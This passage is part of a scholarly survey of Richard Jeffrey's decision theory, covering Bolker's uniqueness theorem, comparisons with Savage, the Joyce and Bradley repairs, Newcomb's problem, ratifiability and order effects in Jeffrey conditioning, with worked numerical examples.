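Bolker's other theorem is about uniqueness. If P and des represent a ranking, then so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (c·des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that satisfy three conditions:

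- ad – bc > 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order
- c·des(T) + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1
- c·des(X) + d > 0 for every X in the algebra, which keeps every probability positive.

No other pairs represent the ranking. Suppose the farmer thinks rain is as likely as not this week, and assigns a desirability of 1 to rain and –1 to a dry week. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = .5 and d = 1 gives the last two columns of this table.

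| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | .5 | 1 | .75 | 2/3 |
| Dry week | .5 | –1 | .25 | –2 |
| Rain or dry week (T) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the original figures, she has no idea whether it will rain, and she welcomes rain as much as she dreads a dry week. On the new figures, she is fairly confident of rain but dreads a dry week three times as much as she welcomes rain. Both sets of figures give the same ranking. Other theories also leave the zero and the unit of utility open, but here the difference remains even when both are fixed. With a = 1.5, rain keeps its desirability of 1 and a dry week gets –3, while the probabilities remain .75 and .25.

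The wider the range of desirabilities, the less the probabilities can vary. If every proposition in the farmer's algebra has a desirability between –1 and 1, c can take any value between –1 and 1, and her probability of rain can be anything from 0 to 1. If some of the finer possibilities have desirabilities as high as 4 or as low as –4, c must lie between –1/4 and 1/4, and the probability of rain between .375 and .625. If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, c can only be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and only the zero and the unit of desirability can still be chosen freely. It is hard to say what preferences without these limits would be like, though. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition for them, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

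A desirability scale that is unlimited only at the top does not fix the probabilities. The transformation in the table turns a desirability of 10 into about 1.67 and one of 100 into about 1.96, and every transformed value stays below 2. Someone's desirabilities can therefore rise without limit on one scale but not on another that is equally good, so the lack of a limit does not measure how intensely she wants anything.

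Some probabilities stay the same. If the farmer does not care whether a coin lands heads, "heads" has a desirability of 0, so the formula multiplies its probability by 1. More generally, the ratio of two propositions' probabilities can change only if she values them differently.

Suppose we try to settle the matter with a bet. We offer the farmer a prize that raises the desirability of her week by 1, whatever the weather, and let her choose between a ticket that wins if it rains and one that wins if it stays dry. (She had thought an offer of either ticket very unlikely, so the table still holds.) On the original figures, the ticket on rain is worth (.5 × 2) + (.5 × –1) = .5, and the ticket on a dry week is worth (.5 × 1) + (.5 × 0) = .5. She is indifferent between them, which seems to prove that her credence in rain is 1/2.

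But the transformed figures also make her indifferent. Rain with the prize now has a desirability of 1 and rain without it 2/3, while a dry week has a desirability of 0 with the prize and –2 without. Her probability of rain is .8 given that she holds the ticket on rain, and .6 given that she holds the other. Both tickets then have a desirability of .4. On this second interpretation, she values the prize six times as much in a dry week as in a wet one, and she takes her own ticket as evidence about the weather. Her ranking of propositions does not rule out this strange state of mind. People who measure credences by bets assume that the prize is worth the same in either case and that the ticket is not evidence about the result.

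### Savage's theory compared

Savage's theory does yield a unique probability measure. Bolker and Jeffrey attributed the difference to the much richer set of preferences that Savage started with. Besides acts like those the cook could never perform, a person may have to rank, under Savage's theory, a gamble in which tomorrow will be fine if a coin lands heads and wet if it lands tails. Broome points out that a coin toss cannot determine the weather, so she has to imagine someone offering her something she believes to be impossible. Jeffrey combined propositions only with "or", "and" and "not", so someone can consider "it will be fine or I'll win the raffle" without changing her beliefs about what causes what. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

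It also changed Jeffrey's view of the St. Petersburg paradox. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize with a utility of 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Theories that allow every gamble have to rule out unlimited utilities, because otherwise someone could use them to construct this game. Jeffrey could allow unlimited desirabilities, because his theory does not require a person to believe that anyone could attach those prizes to those probabilities.

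His other main departure from Savage concerns acts that affect the states. Suppose that a shopkeeper is wondering whether to hire a night guard.

| | Burglary | No burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a guard | –110 | –10 |
| Don't hire one | –100 | 0 |

He is better off by 10 without the guard, whether or not there is a burglary. If he uses the same probability of burglary for both acts, he will never hire one. But he thinks the probability is .02 with a guard and .30 without. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of hiring is (.02 × –110) + (.98 × –10) = –12, and that of not hiring is –30, so he should hire the guard.

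Savage's theory can deal with this case if the shopkeeper redescribes the states so that they do not depend on his choice, for example as "burglars will come whatever I do", "burglars will come only if there is no guard" and "no burglars will come". But to use these states he must already have a view about what the guard would prevent, whereas Jeffrey's formula needs only conditional probabilities. Jeffrey's formula gives Savage's result when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act he chooses and each act leads to a definite consequence in each state.

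Bradley identifies three conditions that a decision must meet for Savage's theory to apply. Each act must have a definite consequence in each state, the value of a consequence must not depend on the state or the act, and the states must be independent of the acts. He uses health insurance to show how easily these conditions fail. A given income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, or less because she can no longer enjoy it. People with insurance may also take less care of themselves. Redescribing the problem can often satisfy any one of the conditions, but it is hard to satisfy all three together, because a vaguer description makes it easier to say what an act will lead to but harder to keep the value of a consequence constant.

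Jeffrey's theory imposes none of these conditions. The insurance buyer gives a separate desirability to each combination of act and state, estimates the probability of each state given each act, and leaves open whatever she doesn't know about the consequences. Bradley considers this a strong advantage of the theory, because real people have to describe their decisions in terms they can judge.

### Objections

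Jeffrey thought it an advantage that a complete ranking does not fix the probabilities, though many decision theorists would consider it a defect. According to *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he argued that other theories offered a spurious uniqueness. People's beliefs and desires are mostly imprecise, he held, and a set of probability and desirability functions represents them better than a single pair. The functions in such a set come in pairs that generally cannot be separated. The farmer's credence of .75 goes with desirabilities of 1 and –3. If we combine it with 1 and –1, "it will rain or it won't" gets a desirability of .5 and is no longer neutral.

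Jeffrey was right that people are imprecise, but this does not fully answer the objection. The theorem assumes a complete and precise ranking of an infinite algebra, and the probabilities still vary. Suppose the farmer has studied the forecasts and is definite that rain is as likely as a coin landing heads. Her ranking of news is still compatible with a credence of .75 in rain, so it leaves out a belief she actually has.

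Another complaint about impartiality is that an axiom in a representation theorem should be plausible before anyone has proved that probabilities and utilities exist. But the reason for accepting impartiality is that the desirability of a disjunction is a probability-weighted average, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Broome admits the problem and adds that Savage has the same one. To test whether two events are equally probable, Savage attached a better prize to one and a worse prize to the other, then swapped them, and he needed a postulate to guarantee that the choice of prizes made no difference. In slides for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker compared impartiality, his own axiom, to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If Bolker was right, Jeffrey's theory assumes in another form part of what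 Savage assumed openly, although impartiality doesn't require anyone to rank an impossible gamble.

The third objection is to the atomless algebra. Real people draw a finite number of distinctions, and the theorem does not cover finite algebras. Atomlessness also rules out complete possible worlds, which some philosophers regard as the proper objects of value. Besides being technically convenient, however, it ensures that the desirability of every proposition depends on the person's beliefs about how that proposition might be true.

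Broome showed that this has consequences in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences all obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, then social utility is the sum of individual utilities. Some economists avoid this conclusion by requiring society to respect people's preferences about final outcomes but not their preferences about risky prospects, which also reflect their beliefs. An atomless algebra has no final outcomes, so they cannot avoid the conclusion this way. Harsanyi's theorem is also harder to prove there. Broome needed to assume that each person's desirabilities are unlimited in both directions, and that for every proposition there is another that she ranks equally and everyone else finds neutral. He gave counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail without strong assumptions.

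### The repairs by Joyce and Bradley

The farmer's case suggests a simple repair, which is to add one comparison of likelihood. She does not care about the coin, so her probability for heads is .5 on every version of the figures. If we also know that she thinks rain exactly as probable as heads, then .5 × (1 + c) = .5, so c = 0, which rules out every other version.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his book on that theory, made a repair of this kind in a much more general setting. He began with two rankings instead of one. One orders propositions by how likely the person thinks them, the other by how much she would prefer them, and she makes both sorts of comparison under various suppositions. With suitable axioms for each ranking and for how they fit together, the probabilities are unique, and so are the desirabilities once someone has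 chosen a zero and a unit. (Joyce designed the theorem to support both evidential and causal decision theory, which rank acts by how good news they would be and by what they would bring about.)

Joyce deliberately gave up the idea that preference alone should determine belief. He thought it wrong to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, partly because doing so requires very strong assumptions about preference. The example of the farmer's two tickets supports his view. Her preferences reveal her credence in rain only if we already know that she does not regard a ticket as evidence about the weather, and that is a fact about her beliefs.

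He also defended the requirements of a complete ranking and an atomless algebra by weakening them. In his view, a rational person need not have ranked infinitely many propositions, as long as she could extend the comparisons she has made to a complete ranking of an atomless algebra without contradicting any of them. Joyce argued that no such defence works for some of the assumptions in rival theories. Peter Fishburn's theory, for example, requires acts that can compensate for anything, including one that would leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. No such act exists, and a reasonable person would not include it in her ranking.

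Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, kept preference as the only starting point and gave people more to have preferences about. He added conditional propositions, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". One of his axioms gives the desirability of a conditional. When T has a desirability of 0, it amounts to

des(if X, then Y) = P(X) × [des(X and Y) – des(X)]

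The farmer can now compare "if it rains, I get the prize" with "if it stays dry, I get the prize". On her original figures, the conditionals are worth .5 × (2 – 1) = .5 and .5 × (0 – (–1)) = .5. On the transformed figures, they are worth .75 × (1 – 2/3) = .25 and .25 × (0 – (–2)) = .5. So if she is indifferent between the two conditionals, her credence in rain cannot be .75. Bradley proved that with preferences like these, degrees of belief are unique and desirabilities are fixed up to the choice of a scale.

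Bradley's theory also clarifies how Jeffrey's and Savage's theories are related. He treats breaking the egg into the bowl as a conjunction of two conditionals: if the egg is good, there will be a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, there will be none. Savage's formula gives the value of such conjunctions, while Jeffrey's gives that of ordinary propositions and their disjunctions. Bradley concludes that the two formulas do not conflict, because they apply to different kinds of prospect.

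One drawback is that the algebra now contains conditionals such as "if this coin lands heads, tomorrow will be fine", and the person has to rank them. Jeffrey had been glad to avoid such combinations, although here she only has to consider the conditional as a possibility, and nobody has to be able to make it true. Bradley also holds that the degree of belief in "if X, then Y" should equal the conditional probability P(Y|X). David Lewis and others have proved that this is impossible, except in trivial cases, if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions and beliefs in them obey the ordinary laws of probability. Many philosophers took these results to refute the equation. Bradley kept it because he thinks it fits the way people reason with conditionals, and gave up the ordinary logic for conditionals instead.

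## Newcomb's problem and the probability of one's own acts, 1969–2004

By Jeffrey's formula, the shopkeeper should hire a night guard because he thinks burglary is much less probable with a guard than without one. The formula uses those two conditional probabilities but not the reason they differ. Here they differ because guards deter burglars. But such probabilities can also differ when an act is only a sign of something the agent cannot affect, and the formula treats that case the same way.

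Newcomb's problem is the best-known example. The physicist William Newcomb thought of it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote about it in his 1963 dissertation and in a 1969 paper.

### Two boxes and a predictor

A woman has two boxes in front of her. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the second. Earlier, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices put the million in the second box if it expected her to take only that one, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both.

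Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent cares only about the money. The figures in brackets are her probabilities for each state, given each act.

| | Million in second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 (.99) | 0 (.01) |
| Take both | 1,001,000 (.01) | 1,000 (.99) |

des(one box) = (.99 × 1,000,000) + (.01 × 0) = 990,000

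des(both) = (.01 × 1,001,000) + (.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

Jeffrey's formula favours taking one box by a huge margin, but the predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. Jeffrey pointed out in *Decision* that taking one box has the higher expected utility as long as the probability that the second box is empty is more than .001 higher given that she takes both than given that she takes one. A predictor who was right 50.1% of the time would be good enough.

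Savage's framework cannot accommodate these figures, and *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) credits Jeffrey with making it possible to represent the predictor.

But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now will change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. In either case, she is $1,000 better off taking both boxes.

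People who favour taking only one box argue that those who do so usually leave rich. Their opponents reply that the predictor decided beforehand whom to make rich. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the second one empty never had a chance of the million, and would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box.

### The causal objection

Between 1978 and 1981, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, and David Lewis argued that a choice should depend on what an act would bring about, not on how welcome the news of it would be. Lewis complained that following Jeffrey's rule means managing the news, by acting to get good news about matters one cannot control.

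Gibbard and Harper replaced the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of a subjunctive conditional, "if I did this, that would happen". Lewis and Skyrms instead took an average over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A and K)

Unlike Jeffrey's formula, this one uses the weights P(K) instead of P(K|A), so any evidence about K that the agent would get from learning she was going to do A does not affect them. In Newcomb's problem, K is either the hypothesis that the million is in the opaque box or the hypothesis that it is not. Whatever probabilities she gives these hypotheses, taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box.

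A medical case makes the same point without a predictor. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might incline people to smoke and also give them cancer. He was wrong, but the smoker in Jeffrey's version believes him. She thinks she has the bad form of the gene with probability .3. People who have it continue smoking with probability .9 and get cancer with probability .2. For everyone else the figures are .5 and .01. Once we know which form someone has, learning whether they smoke doesn't change the probability that they get cancer.

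Her probability of cancer is then .093 given that she continues and .025 given that she quits. The following desirabilities, worked back from Jeffrey's results, give smoking a small advantage whether or not she gets cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 100 |
| Quit | 0 | 95 |

By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of quitting is 92.6 and that of continuing is 90.8, so she should quit. But she believes that quitting won't protect her and would only be a sign that she had the good gene. The causal formula gives 88.6 for quitting and 93.4 for continuing.

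### Knowing one's own inclinations

A defender of Jeffrey's formula can reply that the gene presumably leads her to smoke by making her want to, and that she can notice this craving before she decides. Suppose noticing it raises her probability for the bad gene from .3 to .6. If the gene affects her choice only through the craving, her choice now tells her nothing more about the gene. Her probability of cancer is (.6 × .2) + (.4 × .01) = .124 whether she continues or quits. Continuing then has a desirability of 87.7 and quitting one of 83.2, so Jeffrey's formula agrees with the causal one even though she still doesn't know which gene she has.

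In *Rational Decision and Causality*, Ellery Eells developed a more general version, known as the metatickle defence (the "tickle" is the craving). He argued that a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, they screen off the act from its hidden cause, as the craving did.

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, treats this as a defence that leaves Jeffrey's theory unrevised. The defence requires a great deal of self-knowledge, however. If the smoker misjudges how strong her craving is, or if the gene also weakens her resolve after she has decided to quit, her choice can still be evidence about whether she has the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may know the chooser better than she knows herself, or may have worked out how her reasoning will end, not just which way she leans at the start.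 Even if the defence succeeds for people who know their own minds perfectly, the formula still gives everyone else bad advice.

### Ratifiability, 1983

Jeffrey took the causal objection seriously. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports his 1983 remark that the problem may be seen as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. That year he published a second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, with a new section called "Ratifiability". He wanted to reach the causal theorists' answer without adding causal notions to the theory.

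An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. Jeffrey describes it as "an act of maximum estimated desirability relative to the probability matrix" the agent would have after that decision (quoted in Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*).

His test case was the prisoner's dilemma. Alma and Boris are in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. The table shows only Alma's utilities, taken from *Decision*.

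| | Boris silent | Boris confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Alma silent | 10 | 0 |
| Alma confesses | 11 | 1 |

Alma thinks she and Boris reason alike, so whatever she decides, she gives a probability of .9 to his deciding the same. By Jeffrey's original formula, silence has a desirability of 9 and confession one of 2. Suppose she has finally decided on silence. She is 90% sure that Boris is silent too, and she would be just as sure if she confessed after all. Silence is then worth 9 and confession (.9 × 11) + (.1 × 1) = 10, so silence isn't ratifiable. If she has finally decided to confess, confession is worth 2 and silence only 1. Confession is therefore the only ratifiable choice, and causal decision theory also recommends it. The same reasoning favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

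This depends on distinguishing Alma's decision from her act. Her decision is evidence about Boris, but once it is fixed, her act must give her no further evidence. Bas van Fraassen described a case in which it does, and Jeffrey reported it in the same edition. In this case, Boris is Alma's clone. If she decides on silence but loses her nerve at the last moment, she expects that he will have lost his too. Say she is 90% sure that he will do whatever she does, even given her decision. Then, supposing she has decided on silence, silence is worth 9 and confession 2, as before the test. Silence is now ratifiable and confession is not, although the test was meant to exclude silence.

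In a note to *Decision*, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases", and he referred readers to the 1990 paperback of *The Logic of Decision* for them. He very probably had the clone case in mind.

Skyrms gave a precise definition that avoids the clone problem. An act A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher value when we give the states their probabilities conditional on A:

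Σ P(K|A) × des(A and K) ≥ Σ P(K|A) × des(B and K), for every alternative B

Alma's possible failure of nerve no longer matters, because the calculation never uses the probability of Boris's act given that she departs from her decision. But the K's have to be states that she cannot influence, and picking them out requires a causal judgment. Skyrms pointed out that anyone who has these states can apply the causal formula directly. Joyce went further in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006). He thought that Jeffrey's worries about ratifiability were not compelling, but that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory.

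Sometimes the ratifiability test cannot settle the choice. Skyrms imagined a mean demon who predicts which of two acts a person will choose. If the prediction is correct, she loses 50 for the first act or 100 for the second; if it is wrong, she loses nothing. Whichever act she settles on, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. A nice demon rewards correct predictions, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and both acts are ratifiable. If she is sure that the demon is right and 90% sure that it predicted the first act, the causal formula favours the first act, by .9 to .2, while Jeffrey's favours the second, by 2 to 1.

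The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz once gave this kind of stability some weight, but later argued that it provides no reason for or against an option.

### Newcomb problems as false decisions, 2004

Jeffrey tried recasting ratifiability in papers of 1988 and 1993, but later came to think that Newcomb problems were not genuine decisions. "Elsewhere I have accepted Newcomb problems as decision problems", he wrote in *Decision*, adding that he had accepted two boxes as the correct answer. His new argument appeared in the online draft in the 1990s and in print in *Subjective Probability* (2004). He wrote that "Newcomb problems are like Escher's famous staircase", on which people climb without a break and return to where they started; each step makes sense, but no such staircase could exist.

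His argument uses rigidity, the condition behind his updating rule, which requires that conditional probabilities stay constant. As the shopkeeper decides whether to hire a guard, his probability of hiring one might rise from .5 to 1. The probability of burglary stays at .02 with a guard and .30 without one, so his overall probability of burglary falls from .16 to .02. Jeffrey, following Frank Arntzenius, proposed that treating an act as a cause means expecting it to raise the probability of the effect while these conditional probabilities stay constant.

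The smoker's probabilities conditional on the gene stay constant, while her probability of cancer given each act changes as she thinks about herself.

| Bad gene | She continues | Cancer, if she continues | Cancer, if she quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .01 | .01 |
| .3 | .62 | .093 | .025 |
| .9 | .86 | .189 | .132 |
| 1 | .90 | .20 | .20 |

The desirabilities of her acts therefore shift as she deliberates, so she should not base her decision on the initial figures of 90.8 and 92.6. If she became certain about her gene, in either direction, continuing would have the higher desirability by between 4 and 5. An unsure smoker never reaches that certainty, but she can see that she would prefer continuing either way.

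Her probability of continuing also stays between .50 and .90 in every row. Jeffrey concluded that neither continuing nor quitting is an option for her, because she can't expect to bring the probability of either close to 1. He wrote that she is "trying to discover how [her mind] is already made up".

He added that Newcomb problems supply too much information. Suppose the woman with the boxes is told that 99% of people who take both find the second box empty, that 1% of people who take only one do, and that 99% of those with an empty second box took both. If she adopts all three figures as her own probabilities, they imply that her probability of taking both is 1/2. That probability must change as she moves toward a decision, so at least one of the three figures must change too. In an ordinary decision problem, the last figure would change, but the question here is whether the first two stay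 fixed.

Jeffrey used an urn to show how his formula could favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The urn contains tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion, and the woman's choice and the prediction are separate draws from it. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely. Her probability that the second box is empty is then 2/3 if she takes both boxes and 1/3 if she takes one, so taking one is much more desirable. As she becomes surer of what the urn contains, each draw tells her less about the other. By the time her probability of taking both reaches about .999, the gap between the two conditional probabilities has shrunk from 1/3 to .001, and the two choices are equally desirable. Above that point, Jeffrey's formula favours taking both boxes, as it also does if she becomes just as sure that she will take only one.

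The urn is a good model of a predictor who knows only what sort of person she is. It fits less well if the predictor has copied her train of thought and followed it to the end. She could then reasonably stay 99% confident in the prediction however her inclinations changed, so the first two figures would be constant after all. Jeffrey's test would then count her choice as a cause of the earlier prediction, which is hard to believe. He considered a perfect correlation that lasts throughout deliberation and agreed that taking one box would then remain preferable throughout, but he found such a correlation "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

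Joyce objected to the other half of the argument, that the agent has no real options. A statistic about people with the smoker's gene is evidence about what she will do, but her decision to quit is usually much better evidence. That decision can outweigh the statistic and make her nearly certain that she will quit. He concluded that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and genuine counterexamples to Jeffrey's formula.

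### Can a person who is deciding predict her own act?

Jeffrey and Joyce both assumed that someone can have a credence in an act while still deciding whether to perform it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi held a similar view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Neither Spohn nor Levi objected to predicting other people's acts, or one's own acts on a later occasion.

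Their best-known argument concerns bets. Suppose a woman is choosing between coffee and tea, and coffee is worth 50 cents more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks tea. She can buy it, drink tea, collect the dollar and give up 50 cents' worth of pleasure, so she should pay up to 50 cents. She should pay up to $9.50 for a ticket that pays $10, and nothing for one that pays 40 cents. If these prices measured belief, her credence that she will drink tea would be .50 with the $1 ticket and .95 with the $10 ticket, though she may have been almost certain of choosing coffee before anyone offered her a ticket. The prices depend on the size of the prize and how much she prefers coffee to tea, so they do not reveal her credence.

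Smaller stakes don't help. With a one-cent prize, a woman who knows that she prefers coffee will pay the full cent for a ticket on coffee and nothing for one on tea. If she is indifferent between the drinks, she will choose whichever one her ticket pays on.

The argument succeeds against anyone who defines a credence as a betting rate. But Rabinowicz, in 2002, and Alan Hájek, in 2016, denied that it rules out predicting one's own choice. A bet can measure a credence badly, as it did when the farmer took her ticket as evidence about the weather. The woman may remember that she chose coffee on nine of the last ten mornings, and a friend with the same information could bet on her choice at ordinary odds. It would be strange if she had to discard that information when she started to choose.

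Jeffrey is also less exposed to this argument than de Finetti, because he derived credences from a ranking of news. If the woman gives coffee a desirability of .1 and tea one of –.9, her credence in coffee has to be .9, just as the farmer's figures for rain and a dry week determined her credence in rain. (As with rain, the ranking alone may not settle the desirabilities.)

Spohn's position is stronger at the end of deliberation. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* sets out the difficulty. If the cook is certain that she will break the egg into the bowl, that act is no longer news, so it has the same desirability as a proposition that is true in every case. The desirability of not doing it is undefined. Jeffrey answered in 1977 that we should distinguish the cook's desirabilities before and after she makes up her mind, so that she can still regard the decision as an improvement.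 Joyce accepted this but found it insufficient, because the cook still cannot say that breaking the egg into the saucer would have been better than throwing it away. He proposed using conditional probabilities that remain defined when the condition has probability zero.

Skyrms showed that someone can be certain of her choice much earlier. He proved that if she knows she will conditionalize on whatever she learns and then maximize causal expected utility, and knows how she would break ties, she must already be sure of choosing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so she gives taking one box a probability of zero from the start. Jeffrey's formula then assigns no value to taking one box, so it can't conflict with the causal answer. If she faces the mean demon, no act is ratifiable, so she can't have this much self-knowledge.

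Levi and Spohn also argued that probabilities for present options are useless, since nobody needs to know how likely she is to do something to judge whether it is worth doing. That is nearly right for Jeffrey's formula, which uses the probabilities of states given acts. Jeffrey had always allowed a person to have such conditional probabilities without any probability for the condition. But the shopkeeper may also want to know how likely a burglary is, perhaps because his brother has asked to store some paintings in the shop. He can only place that probability between .02 and .30 until he has some idea whether he will hire the guard.

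In the demon cases, causal decision theorists need the probabilities of acts more than Jeffrey did, because the value of each act depends on how likely the demon is to have predicted it. The person's best evidence about that is her own inclination. If the mean demon is never wrong, the two acts are equally good only if she gives the first a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. With any other probabilities, she has a reason to change her mind. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) looks for a position between the two sides, on which a person regards something as under her control if its probability tracks its desirability.

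## Tests of the updating rule: order, betting losses and likelihood ratios, 1978 to the present

Jeffrey relied on people's training to supply the inputs to his rule, but critics could still ask whether the rule gives sensible results once it has them. One obvious check is to change the order of the inputs. Conditionalization passes because someone who learns E and F for certain ends up with her old credences conditional on "E and F", whichever she learns first. Under Jeffrey's rule, the order often changes the result, which Weisberg describes as historically the most common complaint about the rule.

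### Two observations in either order

Suppose a woman at a crowded party wonders whether her friends Ann and Bob are there. They often go out together, so she gives a credence of .30 to both being there, .30 to neither, and .20 each to Bob alone and Ann alone. She hears a laugh like Bob's and raises her credence that he is there from .50 to .60. Then she glimpses a coat like Ann's and sets her credence that Ann is there to .60 as well.

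| | Both | Only Bob | Only Ann | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .30 | .20 | .20 | .30 |
| After the laugh (Bob .60) | .36 | .24 | .16 | .24 |
| After the coat (Ann .60) | .415 | .20 | .185 | .20 |

If she had seen the coat first and heard the laugh second, again with inputs of .60, the final figures for "only Bob" and "only Ann" would have been swapped. She started with no view about which friend was likelier to be there, yet she ends up with a credence of .615 that one friend is there and .60 that the other is. Which friend gets the higher figure depends only on the order of the evidence.

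This happens because the laugh was also indirect evidence about Ann. It had already raised her credence in Ann to .52, so the coat raised it only from .52 to .60. When the coat came first, it raised that credence from .50 to .60.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates give the same result in either order if and only if neither update alone would change the probabilities that the other sets. They called this condition Jeffrey independence. It fails here because the laugh alone raises the probability for Ann from .50 to .52. If the woman had thought her friends made their plans separately, and given each of the four possibilities .25, she would have finished with .36, .24, .24 and .16 whichever update came first.

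Marc Lange argued in 2000 that it is not a fault in the rule that order can matter, and Weisberg illustrates Lange's argument with a raven. Someone starts with a credence of 1/2 that the raven outside is black. A first glance lowers this to 1/10 and a second raises it to 9/10. If the two numbers come in reverse order, the final credence is 1/10. But reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences. The glance that leads to 9/10 has to multiply the odds on black by 81 when it starts from 1/10, but only by 9 when it starts from 1/2, so the raven can have looked much less clearly black in the reversed case.

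The mathematician Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces the complaint to two assumptions. He accepts the first, that a person who learns the same two things in either order should end up with the same credences. He calls the second, that learning the same thing means arriving at the same new probabilities, "profoundly mistaken". Carnap had already made this point to Jeffrey in letters of the late 1950s. The woman's .60 for Ann reflects everything she knew before she saw the coat, including the laugh. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* likewise rules out any theory that assigns each kind of experience a fixed set of new probabilities, because the new probability of a proposition should depend partly on the old one.

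### Field's formula and Garber's objection

If new probabilities mix old evidence with new, we need another measure of what an observation contributes. In 1978 Hartry Field proposed one that uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds between two propositions to the old odds. When the man looked at the cloth by candlelight, his credences in green, blue and violet went from .30, .30 and .40 to .70, .25 and .05. The odds on green against blue rose from 1:1 to 2.8:1, a Bayes factor of 2.8. The full effect of the glance is to multiply his old probabilities by numbers in the proportions 56:20:3 and rescale the results to add up to 1.

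Field gave each member Eᵢ of the partition a number Gᵢ, the geometric mean of its Bayes factors against every member, itself included. He then rewrote Jeffrey's rule as

P_new(A) = Σᵢ Gᵢ × P_old(A and Eᵢ) / Σᵢ Gᵢ × P_old(Eᵢ)

For a yes-or-no question and a Bayes factor of 3/2, the two G's are about 1.22 and .82. After two observations, the probability of any combination of answers is its old probability times one G from each observation, rescaled. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the order of the observations doesn't matter as long as each observation has the same G's in either order.

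Field wrote Gᵢ as e to the power αᵢ and took the α's to express the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, so the same stimulus always has the same α's. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating a stimulus would then produce near certainty. If the man glances at the cloth again by the same candle and it looks exactly the same, applying the ratios 56:20:3 a second time raises his credence in green from .70 to .88. A third glance raises it to .96, and after five it is above .99. But looking again will not help him tell green from blue if the light is too poor.

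Wagner says Garber's counterexample led philosophers to ignore Field's formula altogether. He thinks this was a mistake because the formula does not need Field's account of stimuli. If the ratios measure what the man learns, an identical second glance has ratios of 1:1:1, and his credences do not change. That seems the right way to save the formula, but it gives up Field's hope of determining the input from the stimulus. Doing so would have partly answered Levi's complaint that Jeffrey's rule takes its inputs as given. Now the man has to judge how much of each glance is new, which depends on what he has already seen.

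### Virtual evidence

An update by virtual evidence takes likelihood ratios as its input, rather than new probabilities. The person judges how strongly the evidence favours each member of a partition over the others, multiplies her old probabilities for the members by numbers in those proportions, and divides each result by their total. Her model doesn't need a proposition describing what she observed.

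Suppose that the laugh favours Bob's being there by 3:2, and the coat favours Ann's being there by 3:2. The woman multiplies her credence in "both" by 3 × 3, "only Bob" by 3 × 2, "only Ann" by 2 × 3 and "neither" by 2 × 2. This gives 2.7, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2. Dividing each by their total, 6.3, gives new credences of about .43, .19, .19 and .19, whichever clue comes first. Her credence that each friend is there is now .62. When she set her credence in Ann's being there to exactly .60 after the laugh, she in effect treated the coat as favouring Ann by only 18:13.

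Jeffrey moved towards ratios in *Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* (1988), where he mistakenly proposed that the two observations would commute if each kept its own factors. A factor is a proposition's new probability divided by its old one. The candlelight factors are 7/3, 5/6 and 1/8, but someone who began with credences of .50, .30 and .20 could not use them, because 7/3 × .50 is more than 1. Wagner found that in Jeffrey's own numerical example, applying the factors in the opposite order produces intermediate "probabilities" that add up to 441/437.

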